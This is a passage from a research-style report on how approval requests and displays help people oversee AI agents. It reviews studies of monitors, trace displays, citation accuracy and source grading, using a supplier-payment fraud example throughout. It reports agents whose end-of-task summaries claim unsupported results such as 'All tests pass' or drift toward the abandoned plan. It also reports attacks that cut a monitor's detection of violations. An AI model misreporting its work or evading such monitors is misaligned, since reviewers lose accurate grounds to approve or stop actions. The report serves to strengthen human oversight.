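The ledger showed no advantage over the log for violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each. Suppose an agent copies salary figures into a spreadsheet, puts a chart from the spreadsheet into a slide deck, and shares the deck. "The deck contains salary data" is true, but a reviewer who can't see how the data got there may not believe it. Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation for these cases. Task length alone did not explain the lack of advantage, since in 12-step tasks reviewers approved 13 of 60 bad requests with the ledger and 20 of 60 with the log. These groups are all small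 and overlap.

Ledger users also approved 7 of 40 local violations, in which the action itself showed the fault and the restriction was on the same screen. Good organisation helps people who read the screen and compare its parts, but it cannot make them do so.

### When the consequence statement is wrong

The participants in this experiment always saw correct statements, but in real use the monitor has to produce them and can get them wrong. In a separate test, it detected 107 of 120 scripted violations, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. It also raised false alarms on 5 of 120 harmless actions. Attacks designed to evade the monitor reduced the number of cumulative violations it caught from 69 to 60 out of 80.

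The test also showed that the monitor relies on both the links between files and the user's own restriction. Without the links, it caught 48 of the 80 cumulative violations. Without the restriction to compare against, it caught 30, and false alarms rose from 5 to 15. Checking an action against what this user forbade evidently works better than a general warning that the action is "sensitive".

A missed violation is dangerous because the screen will look reassuring. Suppose the tracker loses the link to the raw rows and the statement reads, "This will send the invoice summary to the approved auditor." The reviewer then has reason to think that software has checked the file's history and found nothing, whereas a reviewer with a bare prompt at least knows that nobody has checked it. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a confident but wrong summary could cause the automation bias that the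 ledger is supposed to counter, and they call for an experiment to test whether reviewers catch deliberately wrong or incomplete statements.

The closest evidence so far concerns AI models acting as approvers. In *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026), one model summarised a request and another decided whether to approve it. Some requests relied on an authorisation that was flagged as unverified. A summariser that kept this warning in 98% of cases raised the approval rate by only 6 percentage points, while summarisers that weakened or dropped it raised the rate by at least 44 points. People may respond less strongly, but they too could assume that nothing is wrong when they see no warning.

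The links to events are a safeguard only if reviewers open them. The ledger's speed is little reassurance, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a clearer display of an agent's work helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but did not make them meaningfully more accurate.

It is safer to let software settle the cases it can than to rely on the reviewer. When Hossain and colleagues let the monitor block actions directly, the number of attack runs with an unauthorised action fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. Both agents ran on small open models in a simulated workplace, so the results may not hold for stronger models.

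### Separating verified facts from the agent's summary

Even a careful approval request will usually mix facts that software has checked with statements that only the agent has made. *HANSEL* (2026) describes a web agent whose summary says it found a product that meets every condition, although the agent had failed to apply the right filters and missed a qualifying option. The user can discover this only by checking what the agent did. If the screen presents everything in the same typeface and tone, such a summary looks as reliable as the product's price.

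Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, propose a way to keep the two apart. The agent fills in a structured form that names the tool, the target, the expected effect, any limits and the destination. Software treats every entry as an unproven claim and compares it with facts it holds independently, including the user's authorised request, the current policy and the actual tool call. For a numerical limit, the test is

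amount in the call ≤ amount the agent claims ≤ amount the user authorised

Suppose a user authorises the export of 50 records. If the agent claims it will export 50 but the call would export 500, the check fails because the claim does not match the call. If the agent claims 500 and the call would export 500, the claim is accurate, but the check still fails because the user authorised only 50.

Under Zhu and Wang's rules, a contradiction on an essential point leads to refusal, and a missing or uncertain fact leads to human review. If everything matches, the action can go ahead unless it is high-risk, in which case it still goes to a person. A proven contradiction outweighs a gap elsewhere in the record. Hossain and colleagues' definition gives the gap priority, so an incomplete record yields "unknown" even if the rest of it already proves a violation. Zhu and Wang's order is better for a reviewer,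 who should be told about the raw invoice rows even if the tracker can no longer trace some other input.

The screen can show the agent's free-text summary, but the summary is not grounds for approval. If the agent reports high uncertainty, the action goes to review, but a report of low uncertainty has no effect.

Zhu and Wang recommend that a review screen separate verified facts from the model's declarations, and show which checks passed, which failed and which the software could not complete. They add that the screen must not imply that passing every check proves the action right. If a fraudster's account number is already in the supplier database, a payment to it may pass every check.

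No reviewer has used the proposed screen, and the evidence comes from a software test on 136 scenarios that the researchers wrote themselves. A check that accepted any written justification let through 60 of the 96 actions with serious contradictions, while the full check let through none. But the same rules determined both the program's behaviour and the correct answers, so the test shows only that the program follows its design.

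A more readable display does not solve this problem by itself. *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) replaces terminal text with a browser page where the user can read and edit the drafted email, the plan or the code changes. This is far easier than judging a command, although the paper offers only three demonstrations and no user study. However, the agent both supplies the page's content and carries out the approved action. Unless other software ensures that the email it sends is the one on the page, the user is still relying on the agent's own account of what it will do.

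### The supplier payment

Suppose that the invented company has a written rule about changed accounts. The request for the €48,200 could then begin like this:

Suppose an agent needs approval to pay a supplier. It should quote the approver's own rule, "Telephone the supplier before paying a changed account," and state the exact action from the payment call, "Pay €48,200 to the account ending 7731." It should then explain that the full amount would go to an account number that came from an incoming email and differs from the one in the supplier portal, with links to the email and the portal record. The agent should also say that it doesn't know whether anyone has telephoned the supplier, and that the call log shows no call. If the agent states that the supplier has changed banks, it should label that statement as its own and unverified.

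Here the software has traced the origin of an account number rather than a file. The telephone check is marked as unknown because a colleague may have called the supplier without logging the call. The reviewer can find out by asking colleagues or calling the supplier.

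## Choosing evidence from the agent's record of its work

The request to pay €48,200 rested on a few entries in the agent's record: the email, the portal page and an empty call log. Someone has to pick such entries out of a trace that may have dozens of steps, and reviewers can hardly weigh an entry they aren't shown. Designers have five main ways to present a long trace. They can show the full log, reduce it to a summary or flowchart of the process, or write a short text whose citations open the relevant screenshots. They can also list the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, or reopen the web pages as the agent saw them.

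### What an agent's own summary leaves out

Many agents already write a summary at the end of a task. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with the logs of 5,851 real programming sessions. A typical session contained 59 actions and a typical summary made four claims. On average, the claims covered about one action in eleven.

A summary has to be shorter than the log, so low coverage is not a fault in itself. Claiming an outcome that nothing in the log supports is more serious. One summary included the line "All tests pass" when no test had run and the log held only file reads and text searches. This matters because readers rely on such lines. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found in interviews with 17 experienced developers that they aim for efficient rather than perfect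 oversight, for instance by treating test results as a guarantee that code is correct.

Summaries resembled the log when agents had followed their plans, but the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its summary resembled the plan instead. The measure is coarse because it sorts all actions into six types and compares only a handful of claims, and it can't show what the agent intended. Still, a reviewer who approved the plan may be reassured by a summary that matches it, even though the agent did something else.

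Another model may not reliably check whether the log supports an agent's claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge this for each claim, then coded 99 of the claims by hand. The model accepted 66 of the 99, while the human coder accepted 36, so they drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) proposes linking each claim to the action that produced the result, the file it produced and the check that tested it. If an agent wrote "All tests pass" without a test run to link to, a reviewer could see that the link was missing. Ordinary software copies the underlying records, and a model groups them and draws the links. The model may group them badly, so the tool keeps the original records available. The paper works through examples from data analysis and programming but doesn't test whether reviewers catch more errors with these links.

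### Errors that people miss in a full log

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people check Magentic-UI's work, each with 12 participants. The aquarium question comes from the first study, which used the agent's ordinary display. It shows how people can miss an error even when it is visible.

In six of the twelve attempts to work out the family's saving, the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them worked out the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents can get a different price. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment.

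Many participants looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed odd. This fails when the agent makes a plausible guess, because a total based on a guessed price looks as ordinary as one based on the real price. Those who read the trace found it long and repetitive, especially when they returned to it after other work. One participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent wasn't using the official website.

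A full log also has gaps that careful reading can't fill. In another task, the agent had to collect every tuna appetiser from a recipe site, and it failed in five of ten attempts, usually because it didn't scroll down to a section of appetisers whose heading was already visible. The log recorded what the agent did, but readers had to work out for themselves what it should have done next.

### Flowchart, citations and checklist

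In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three ways of presenting finished tasks that were shorter than the full trace, which stayed available beside each one. A flowchart showed each important action in a box, with arrows for the order. Cited text explained the answer, and its underlined phrases opened screenshots. A checklist separated requirements from assumptions. Requirements were conditions that anyone could write down before the task began, such as searching for trains on a Friday. Assumptions were choices the agent had made along the way, such as pricing a museum membership without guests.

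Participants decided whether each answer was correct, and could also reply that they had too little information, which counted as right for some tasks.

| Design | Wrong answers detected | Right answers accepted | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The checklist did best on both kinds of answer, but its users took over two minutes longer per task. The detection rates correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements, and the judgements for each design concern just two wrong answers. Each design also had its own set of tasks, so one unusually hard error among the flowchart's tasks could account for much of the gap. Designers can reasonably take the ranking as a hint, but not as firm evidence.

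The researchers also annotated every screenshot by hand, and where the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, they marked it as met. The checklist could therefore make the agent's mistakes about what it had done easier to look up, but it could not correct them.

On average, participants liked the checklist best and the full trace least, but they ranked the full trace first for checking an answer. Checklist users went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for flowchart users and twice for cited-text users. Some participants complained that the checklist took facts out of context, and one said the facts were hard to fit into a decision.

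### Why a sensible process persuades people

Participants who defended wrong answers by calling the agent's process "reasonable" were often partly right. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process. In the aquarium task, a summary might read "found ticket prices, multiplied by four visits, compared with annual passes", whether the agent read the youth price from the website or made it up. The error lies in how the agent carried out a single step, and a summary of the process leaves out that detail.

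Probability theory gives a way to state the problem:

odds that the result is right, after seeing the evidence = odds before × (chance of seeing this evidence if the result is right ÷ chance of seeing it if the result is wrong)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 75% of answers are right, and that the steps look sensible for 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. Seeing sensible steps then raises the chance that the answer is right from 75% to only 77%. Suppose the reviewer instead sees a screenshot of the youth price on the aquarium's own site, which would exist for 95% of right answers but only 30% of wrong ones. The chance then rises from 75% to about 90%.

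This suggests that an agent should prefer entries that would probably look different if the action were wrong. "Read the email, matched the invoice, prepared the payment" would be equally accurate whether the change of bank was honest or fraudulent. The supplier portal is more informative, because a supplier that had really moved its account might well have updated its details there. An agent that selects whatever supports its answer will tend to pick less informative entries like the invoice match, because a matching invoice is easy to find and nearly always there.

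The mere presence of evidence persuaded people too. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display had "supporting evidence for all the criteria" they could think of. Others did not open all the screenshots when several supported the same point.

Removing the process altogether would still be a mistake, because some participants found errors by noticing that a step was missing. For example, the agent had never checked whether the author of a review had a child. Reviewers need to see enough of the sequence to spot such omissions, along with the details of the steps the result depends on.

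### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption scrolled to the relevant text and highlighted the relevant part of the screenshot. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong, and this time the researchers balanced the tasks across the two interfaces.

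People who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one, although the interval around that difference includes zero. In this small sample, overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers that users of the old interface had rejected.

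Participants who missed an error rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface, compared with 3.6 with the old one. With the new interface, they were also more confident than participants who caught an error, who averaged 4.2. An organisation that asked reviewers to pass cases they were unsure about to a colleague would therefore miss many of the cases that most needed a second look.

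The green ticks may partly explain this. As in the second study, they were based on the trace's account of what the agent had achieved, even when that account was wrong. One participant objected that a tick looked "100% confident". Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and then miss errors elsewhere. An approval request should therefore show ticks only for claims that software has checked against a trusted record.

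The study may understate how much the interface can help. Participants could use a browser freely, and many repeated the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two conditions. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday work.

### Pages restored to the state the agent saw

A link to a web page often doesn't restore the searches and filters that made the page relevant. If an agent searched for apartments in Detroit, chose a student filter and sorted by price, the link may open an unfiltered list. *HANSEL* describes a system that repeats the agent's recorded clicks, searches and scrolling to restore the page, then highlights the relevant parts in red. The reviewer can use the restored page as normal. In the paper's example, the agent searched Highland Park instead of Detroit, and the reviewer can correct the location while keeping the other settings.

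Two researchers labelled the steps in 96 traces of web tasks, counting a step as evidence if a person would need it to follow or check how the agent reached its answer. The average trace had 12.26 steps, of which 3.09 were evidence. The rest were mostly page loading, abandoned searches and failed attempts.

A language model then selected evidence pages on its own, picking 227 of the 497 pages visited. About 80% of its picks matched the researchers' labels, and it found 86% of the 211 pages they had marked, missing about 29. Of the passages it highlighted, 84% were relevant and visible on the page. Some of the others did not appear on the page because the model had mistaken the agent's reasoning for page content.

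Fourteen people then checked eight answers each, four with the restored pages and four with a conventional display of the answer and source links. Both displays included the step-by-step trace. Participants could accept the agent's answer or submit a corrected one.

- Those who ended with the right answer took 130 seconds on average with restored pages, compared with 168 without.
- They rated their effort at 2.9 out of 7, compared with 4.4.
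- They finished half of these tasks without opening another browser, compared with 2 of 42 under the conventional display.
- Across all tasks, 82% of submitted answers were right with restored pages and 75% without, a difference that could easily be chance.

When the agent's answer was wrong, participants submitted the right one in 19 of 28 cases (68%) with restored pages and 17 of 28 (61%) without. Confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. Some participants used the pages as a starting point for their own checks. Others made the same "reasonable process" error even with real web pages in front of them. They only confirmed that the agent had taken the steps they expected and accepted the answer without checking whether those steps were correct.

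The time saved is useful in itself, because an office can use it to read other requests carefully. But the participants worked with a researcher present and knew their task was to find the correct answer. Reviewers with a queue to clear will probably check less, and the faster display may let them accept wrong answers sooner.

### Finding facts and judging results

Some experiments report much larger gains in accuracy from a better display. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested VibeTrace, which draws a programming agent's work as a branching diagram. Twenty people answered multiple-choice questions about what had happened in a trace and where it had gone wrong. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) asked eight people to look up details such as how long a step took or which files the agent had produced. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through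 Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 people looked for faulty steps in solutions to school maths problems, and those who saw an interactive graph did best.

| Study | What people had to do | Accuracy, plain display | Accuracy, new display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Answer questions about a trace | 76% | 95% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Look up details in a trace | 80% | 93% |
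| Zhou and colleagues | Find a faulty step in a written solution | 74% | 86% |
| *HANSEL* | Check an answer and correct it if wrong | 75% | 82% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Judge whether an answer is right | 73% | 77% |

In the first three rows, everything a person needed was on the screen, while in the last two, the decisive fact could be something the agent had never looked for. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) fits this pattern. In that study, 16 people who could inspect an agent's work step by step found slightly more problems per session (2.12 compared with 1.75), but their success rate hardly changed (53% compared with 50%). The pattern is only suggestive because the studies differ in so many ways, but it would explain why a diagram did well in one experiment and a flowchart did badly in another.

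A reviewer approving an action is usually in the situation described in the last two rows. They have to decide whether the payment is right, and even if they understand perfectly how the agent prepared it, they won't learn that nobody telephoned the supplier. An approval request therefore needs some information that the agent's list of actions doesn't contain.

### Assumptions and failed searches

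In the second Magentic-UI study, participants praised the lists of assumptions, and two used them to find errors. The lists also showed that the agent could have made other choices, whereas people reading a cited text tended to follow the agent's reasoning.

An agent makes too many small choices to list them all, so a request should include those that would change the action if wrong, starting with the most consequential. For the supplier payment, "I assumed that the email came from the supplier" belongs at the top, while "I assumed that the invoice is in euros" can stay in the log if the order confirms the currency. A short list can also mislead. Some participants in the third study saw few assumptions and reasonably suspected that the display had missed some.

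It is less clear that drawing attention to assumptions improves decisions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan before giving a verdict. This group missed fewer errors than people who had to imagine a step changing or failing, but did not differ significantly from people who received no prompt. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the group's odds of an accurate verdict were less than half those of the unprompted group. The two analyses conflict, and answering a question about assumptions differs from reading a list of them, so the evidence for such lists is still mostly that users say they find them helpful.

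The agent should list failed searches separately. One participant in the second Magentic-UI study ranked the checklist first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other designs conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any". A useful entry gives what the agent looked for, where it looked and what it found. For the payment, the entry could read, "Searched the call log for this supplier since the email arrived. Found no calls." If the agent had not searched the log, the entry could instead read, "Did not search the call log", so the reviewer would know where to look next.

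A system that keeps only the steps behind the answer will tend to lose this information. HANSEL excludes failed attempts and blocked pages from its definition of evidence, and tells the model to drop abandoned plans. This keeps the display compact, but it could also remove the unsuccessful search for a youth price, which is the best clue that the agent guessed. HANSEL can still show that an agent consulted no source at all. When an agent answered a question about a wheelchair-accessible bar from what it already knew, the display had no evidence pages to show. An approval request could include the sentence "The agent consulted no source for this."

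### Links and the full log

Each important fact should link to its source as the agent saw it. A link to a web page should restore the filters, search terms and position on the page, and a link to an email should open the whole message, not just the sentence with the account number. The live page may no longer show the price the agent read. A reviewer about to approve a payment may therefore need a saved copy to check what the agent saw, as well as the live page to check the current price.

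Each of these facts should link to the relevant entry in the full log. People dislike reading the log from the beginning, but all twelve participants in the third Magentic-UI study used the text trace at some point, and the new interface's links led to it. Access to the full log also lets reviewers find evidence pages that a model like HANSEL's missed, which they couldn't do if they saw only the selected entries.

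The link should lead to a trusted record wherever one exists. Users interviewed for *ReUseIt* (2025), a study of web agents, wanted confirmation that an agent had done what it said, and the paper suggests flagging any mismatch between the agent's summary and the state of the page. In the payment case, "Found no calls" should link to the search the software ran, including the dates and telephone numbers it covered. If the agent searched for the number given in the email, the reviewer can see that and search again for the number the company already had.

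## Grading the sources behind each claim

A reviewer can follow a link to read the supplier's email, but to judge how far to trust it, they also need to know who sent it and whether anything else supports it. Military intelligence officers ask the same two questions about each incoming report and record their answers as a two-character grade.

### The Admiralty Code

British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty Code during the Second World War, and NATO forces still use it. Each report gets a letter for the source's reliability, judged mainly on its record, and a number for the information's credibility, which is how likely it is to be true given everything else the officer knows. A report graded B2 comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true. The table below shortens the definitions in Icard (2024), *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence*.

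| Letter | Source reliability | Number | Information credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: no doubts, and a perfect record | 1 | Confirmed: independent sources confirm it, and it fits other information |
| B | Usually reliable: minor doubts, and right most of the time | 2 | Probably true: unconfirmed, but fits other information |
| C | Fairly reliable: some doubts, but has been right before | 3 | Possibly true: unconfirmed, and agrees with some other information |
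| D | Not usually reliable: serious doubts, but has been right before | 4 | Doubtfully true: unconfirmed but possible, with no other information on the subject |
| E | Unreliable: a record of wrong information | 5 | Improbable: unconfirmed, and other information contradicts it |
| F | Cannot be judged: no basis for a rating | 6 | Cannot be judged: no basis for a rating |

Any letter can go with any number. F and 6 mean only that the officer has no basis for a judgment, so they are not the worst grades.

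Under NATO's rules, officers judge the reliability of a source and the credibility of its information independently. An excellent source can pass on a false rumour (A5), and a known liar can report something that several other people confirm (E1). In both cases, a single grade would hide the mismatch between the source and the information.

However, the two judgements can't be fully independent. When an officer knows nothing else about a report, the source's record is the best guide to whether it is true. Samet (1975) makes this objection in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* and adds evidence that officers don't use the scales independently in practice.

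### How officers use the code

Samet describes a field exercise that Baker, McKendry and Mace reported in 1968. Fewer than half of the reports in the exercise carried ratings. Of the ratings officers gave, 87% paired matching levels, such as A1, B2 or C3, and B2 alone made up 74%. By Icard's count, officers never used 21 of the 36 possible combinations.

Some matching between the reliability and credibility ratings is reasonable, because reliable sources should produce more true reports. But a commander who sees B2 on three reports out of four can't use that rating to tell those reports apart. In a follow-up study, officers on an intelligence course differed from their instructors' answers about 15% of the time on reliability and 49% of the time on credibility. A flow chart that guided them through the rating didn't improve their ratings.

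Samet then studied how people read the grades by giving 37 army captains near the end of an intelligence course one half of a grade and asking them how likely each possible other half was. Ten answered as if the two scales were unrelated. The other 27 expected the levels to match, for example that a report from a B source would most likely be a 2.

The captains also estimated the chance that a graded report, such as a warning of an attack on their camp, would prove true. Their average estimates were 96% for A1, 75% for E1 and 38% for A5. Lowering credibility by one level reduced their estimates about as much as lowering reliability by two. They therefore relied more on credibility, which the officers in the follow-up study had found harder to grade.

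The captains largely agreed on which grades were better than others, but not on what each one meant. "Fairly reliable" suggested a 40% chance of truth to one officer and 80% to another, and "possibly true" produced the same spread. Such grades may be good enough for deciding which report to read first. They are less useful to someone who must approve or refuse a payment, because that decision depends on how likely the claim is, not on whether it is likelier than another claim. (The section on probability and confidence covers the wording itself.)

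In two small experiments, intelligence analysts judged information less consistently when its two ratings did not match. In later experiments with 74 analysts and 175 members of the public, people were most consistent when the ratings differed moderately, as in A3. The earlier result also turned out to depend on how the researchers had scored consistency. It is therefore unclear whether mismatched ratings confuse people.

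### False corroboration

A credibility grade of 1 requires confirmation from independent sources. Samet asks what an officer should do when several sources "confirm" one another by repeating the same improbable story. That depends on whether the sources learned the story separately.

Suppose a claim starts with odds of 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20%. Two reports then support it, and each is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. If the reports are independent, both multiply the odds:

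¼ × 4 × 4 = 4, or odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 80%

If the second report merely copies the first, it would appear whether or not the claim was true. It therefore multiplies the odds by 1:

¼ × 4 × 1 = 1, or even odds, a probability of 50%

Often nobody knows whether a second report copies the first. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it does, and that an independent report would appear 80% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Once the first report exists, the second appears 90% of the time if the claim is true (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) and 60% of the time if it is false (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2). The second report therefore multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 60%. A report known to be independent would have raised it to 80%, so the even chance of copying removes two thirds of the increase.

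People seem to make little allowance for whether several reports rely on the same source. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, gave 240 adults invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles that cited four different experts, and another read four that all cited the same expert. Both groups also read one pessimistic article. A third group read one optimistic article and one pessimistic one.

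On a 100-point scale, people who had read four experts were 15 points more confident than the third group that the economy would improve. Those who had read one expert four times were 13 points more confident than the third group. Most of them could pick out the experts they had read about, so they had noticed the repetition.

Trusting the repeated expert might be sensible if each journalist had checked that expert's credentials, so Yousif and colleagues repeated the experiment with student essays, whose writers could not have verified anything. The gap between the true and the false consensus was again negligible. In another experiment, asking people to identify the sources before giving their opinion also made little difference. Printing the source beside each item may therefore not be enough, and the agent should state explicitly in its request when two items have the same origin.

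Security teams that exchange warnings about cyberattacks have the same difficulty. Kantor, Egan and colleagues (2017) recommend in *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* that every warning state whether it is original or derives from an earlier one. They also show that grades are hard to combine even when neither report copies the other. Two "medium confidence" reports might strengthen each other, or might both come from people who had expected something serious and found little.

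An AI agent can easily mistake several documents from one source for independent confirmation. In the supplier case, the email might come with a letter announcing the new account. The agent might reply to ask whether the change is genuine and be told yes, and a colleague might note "new bank details received" in the supplier's file. All four documents depend on one mailbox, which a fraudster may control. A telephone call would be independent only if the caller used a number the company already had.

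An approval request should therefore count original sources rather than documents. The file tracking described earlier could help with the colleague's note if the software had logged how the note was created, but it could not show that two websites had copied a third.

### A single probability or a rating with reasons

Samet proposed replacing both scales with one number, the probability that the report is true, based on everything known, including the source's record. Intelligence services would still track each source's record, but mainly to manage the sources. A number would remove the disagreement over what "possibly true" means, and software could use it directly.

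Giving a single probability would not improve the judgement behind it. Samet notes that the numbers are useful only if about 70% of the reports given a 70% chance turn out to be true, and expected raters to find this difficult. Readers also can't tell from a single number what to do next. "30% likely" could describe a claim from an unknown sender that nobody has checked, or one that a trusted source made and another disputed. A telephone call might settle the first, but the second requires a closer look at the disagreement.

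Medicine takes another approach with GRADE, a system that panels use when writing treatment guidelines. They rate the whole body of evidence on one outcome, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, and express their certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high, and observational studies usually start at low. The panel lowers the rating for specified faults:

- a risk of bias in how researchers ran the studies
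- results that disagree with one another
- evidence about different patients or treatments from those in question
- estimates too imprecise to settle the matter
- signs that unfavourable results went unpublished

It can also raise the rating, for example when an effect is very large, and it records its reason for each change.

GRADE was designed for collections of studies, and an email about a bank account is nothing like a randomised trial, but two of its practices would still suit an approval request. The first is to rate all the evidence together on the question that matters, in this case whether the account belongs to the supplier, as well as rating each document separately. The second is to print the reason beside the rating. A reviewer who reads "Low, because everything depends on one unconfirmed email" knows what is missing, which a rating of F5 or "30%" would not show.

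### What a citation adds

Grading a source assumes that it contains the claim, which readers tend to take for granted when they see a citation. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot questions and rate how much they trusted the answers. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were links taken at random from other people's questions.

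Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, though random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one. Participants could check a citation by hovering over its number to see the web address, but they did so for only 193 of 1,976 answers with citations, just under 10%.

Participants who checked trusted the answers less, although this may be because doubtful people check more. Sohn et al. (2025) cite similar evidence that users' trust falls sharply when they find that a source doesn't match the answer. The participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment had nothing at stake, so a reviewer about to release €48,200 might check more often, though one with fifty requests waiting might not.

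Unchecked citations often don't support the claims they are attached to. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject, but the cited pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. A reviewer who opens a link and finds a relevant page therefore can't assume that the page supports the claim.

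More searching lowered the share of supported claims for the two models the researchers examined in detail. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links worked just as well at the higher limit.

These figures may overstate the problem. The method applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some that the model may not have meant it to cover. A model also scored the citations, after people had reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts, and it counted uncertain cases as failures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) lists different results from other tests. Citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94% on one benchmark, and the best system reached 65% for citation quality on another. Newer models may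 also do better. But even at 94% accuracy, about one claim in seventeen would lack support from the cited page.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced where such errors arise in three research systems, each a team of agents that search, take notes and write a report. Agents that worked on one document at a time made the fewest mistakes, in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sentences or extracts sampled. In one of the systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, an agent that summarised several documents together made mistakes in 62% of sentences. Many of these were citation errors rather than invented facts, such as a sentence that relied on a note with no source or cited only some of its sources. The researchers used a model to find the errors, and its verdicts matched human ones on 38 of 50 sentences.

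They then told AI-Q's lead agent to avoid uncited information, and gave it extracts from the original pages instead of another agent's notes. The share of claims supported by their citations rose by about five percentage points. Because an approval request is so short, it can go further and quote the exact line of the email that gives the account number. The grade can then be attached to the email itself, not to the agent's notes about it. If a statement in those notes has no source, the agent should say so in the request and leave the statement ungraded.

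### Who assigns the grade

The agent is a poor choice to grade its own evidence. It selected that evidence and wrote the request, so whatever led it to believe an unreliable email may also lead it to grade the email highly.

A model can also respond to a source's name or appearance without knowing its record. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) describes asking three models to rate news outlets without giving them a definition of reliability, so they had to rely on impressions from their training. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models that read images have built-in levels of trust in particular news brands, and warns that someone could exploit this to make bad content look credible. It covers only eight outlets, but the same weakness might lead a model to trust a forged letter with a supplier's logo.

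Software can grade reliability if it has a log of which past statements proved right. If a source has been right *s* times out of *n*, a simple estimate of its reliability is

(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

Adding 1 to the number of correct statements and 2 to the total keeps a short record from looking perfect. A source with three correct statements out of three gets 80%, while one with fifty out of fifty gets 98%. With no record, the formula gives 50%, which would look like a finding, so the request should show "cannot be judged" instead.

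Such a log includes only statements that somebody later checked, and those may not be typical. Samet suggests rating a source separately for each kind of information it provides, which matters here because a supplier may have been right about fifty delivery dates and never have announced a new bank account. The log also measures only the supplier's reliability, so if a thief has taken over the supplier's mailbox, the fifty honest messages are no evidence that the next one is honest.

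Most web pages have no track record for accuracy. An agent finds a page through a search, takes a fact from it and never returns, and nobody records whether the fact was right. Nearly all such pages deserve an F on the Admiralty scale, which means their reliability can't be judged, so the grades give the reviewer little help.

People judge unfamiliar pages by other features. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) lists 77 comments by people who reviewed the web sources behind an AI service's answers, many of them in Icelandic. They objected to partisan sites, opinion pieces and an article behind a paywall, and several wanted the primary source. An agent can report features like these without claiming to know a page's record. It can state who published the page and when, and whether the publisher had first-hand knowledge.

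Judging credibility is harder to automate because it depends on everything else known about the subject. Software can detect that two account numbers differ, but not whether the supplier mentioned a change of bank at a meeting last month. Software should report agreements and conflicts between records, and leave the reviewer to decide how much they matter.

### Grades for the supplier payment

Suppose that the invented company's past checks have found the supplier portal usually right and the call log sometimes incomplete. The Admiralty Code would then give these grades:

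| Item | Claim it supports | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | The supplier has moved to the new account | F5 | Nobody knows who sent it, and the portal contradicts it |
| Supplier portal | The old account is still current | B3 | It is usually right, and earlier payments agree with it, but the email does not |
| Invoice and order | The company owes €48,200 | B1 | The company's own order confirms the supplier's invoice |
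| Call log | Nobody has telephoned the supplier | C4 | Staff sometimes forget to log calls, and there is no other information |

The agent's statement that the supplier has changed banks gets no grade of its own, because it only repeats the email.

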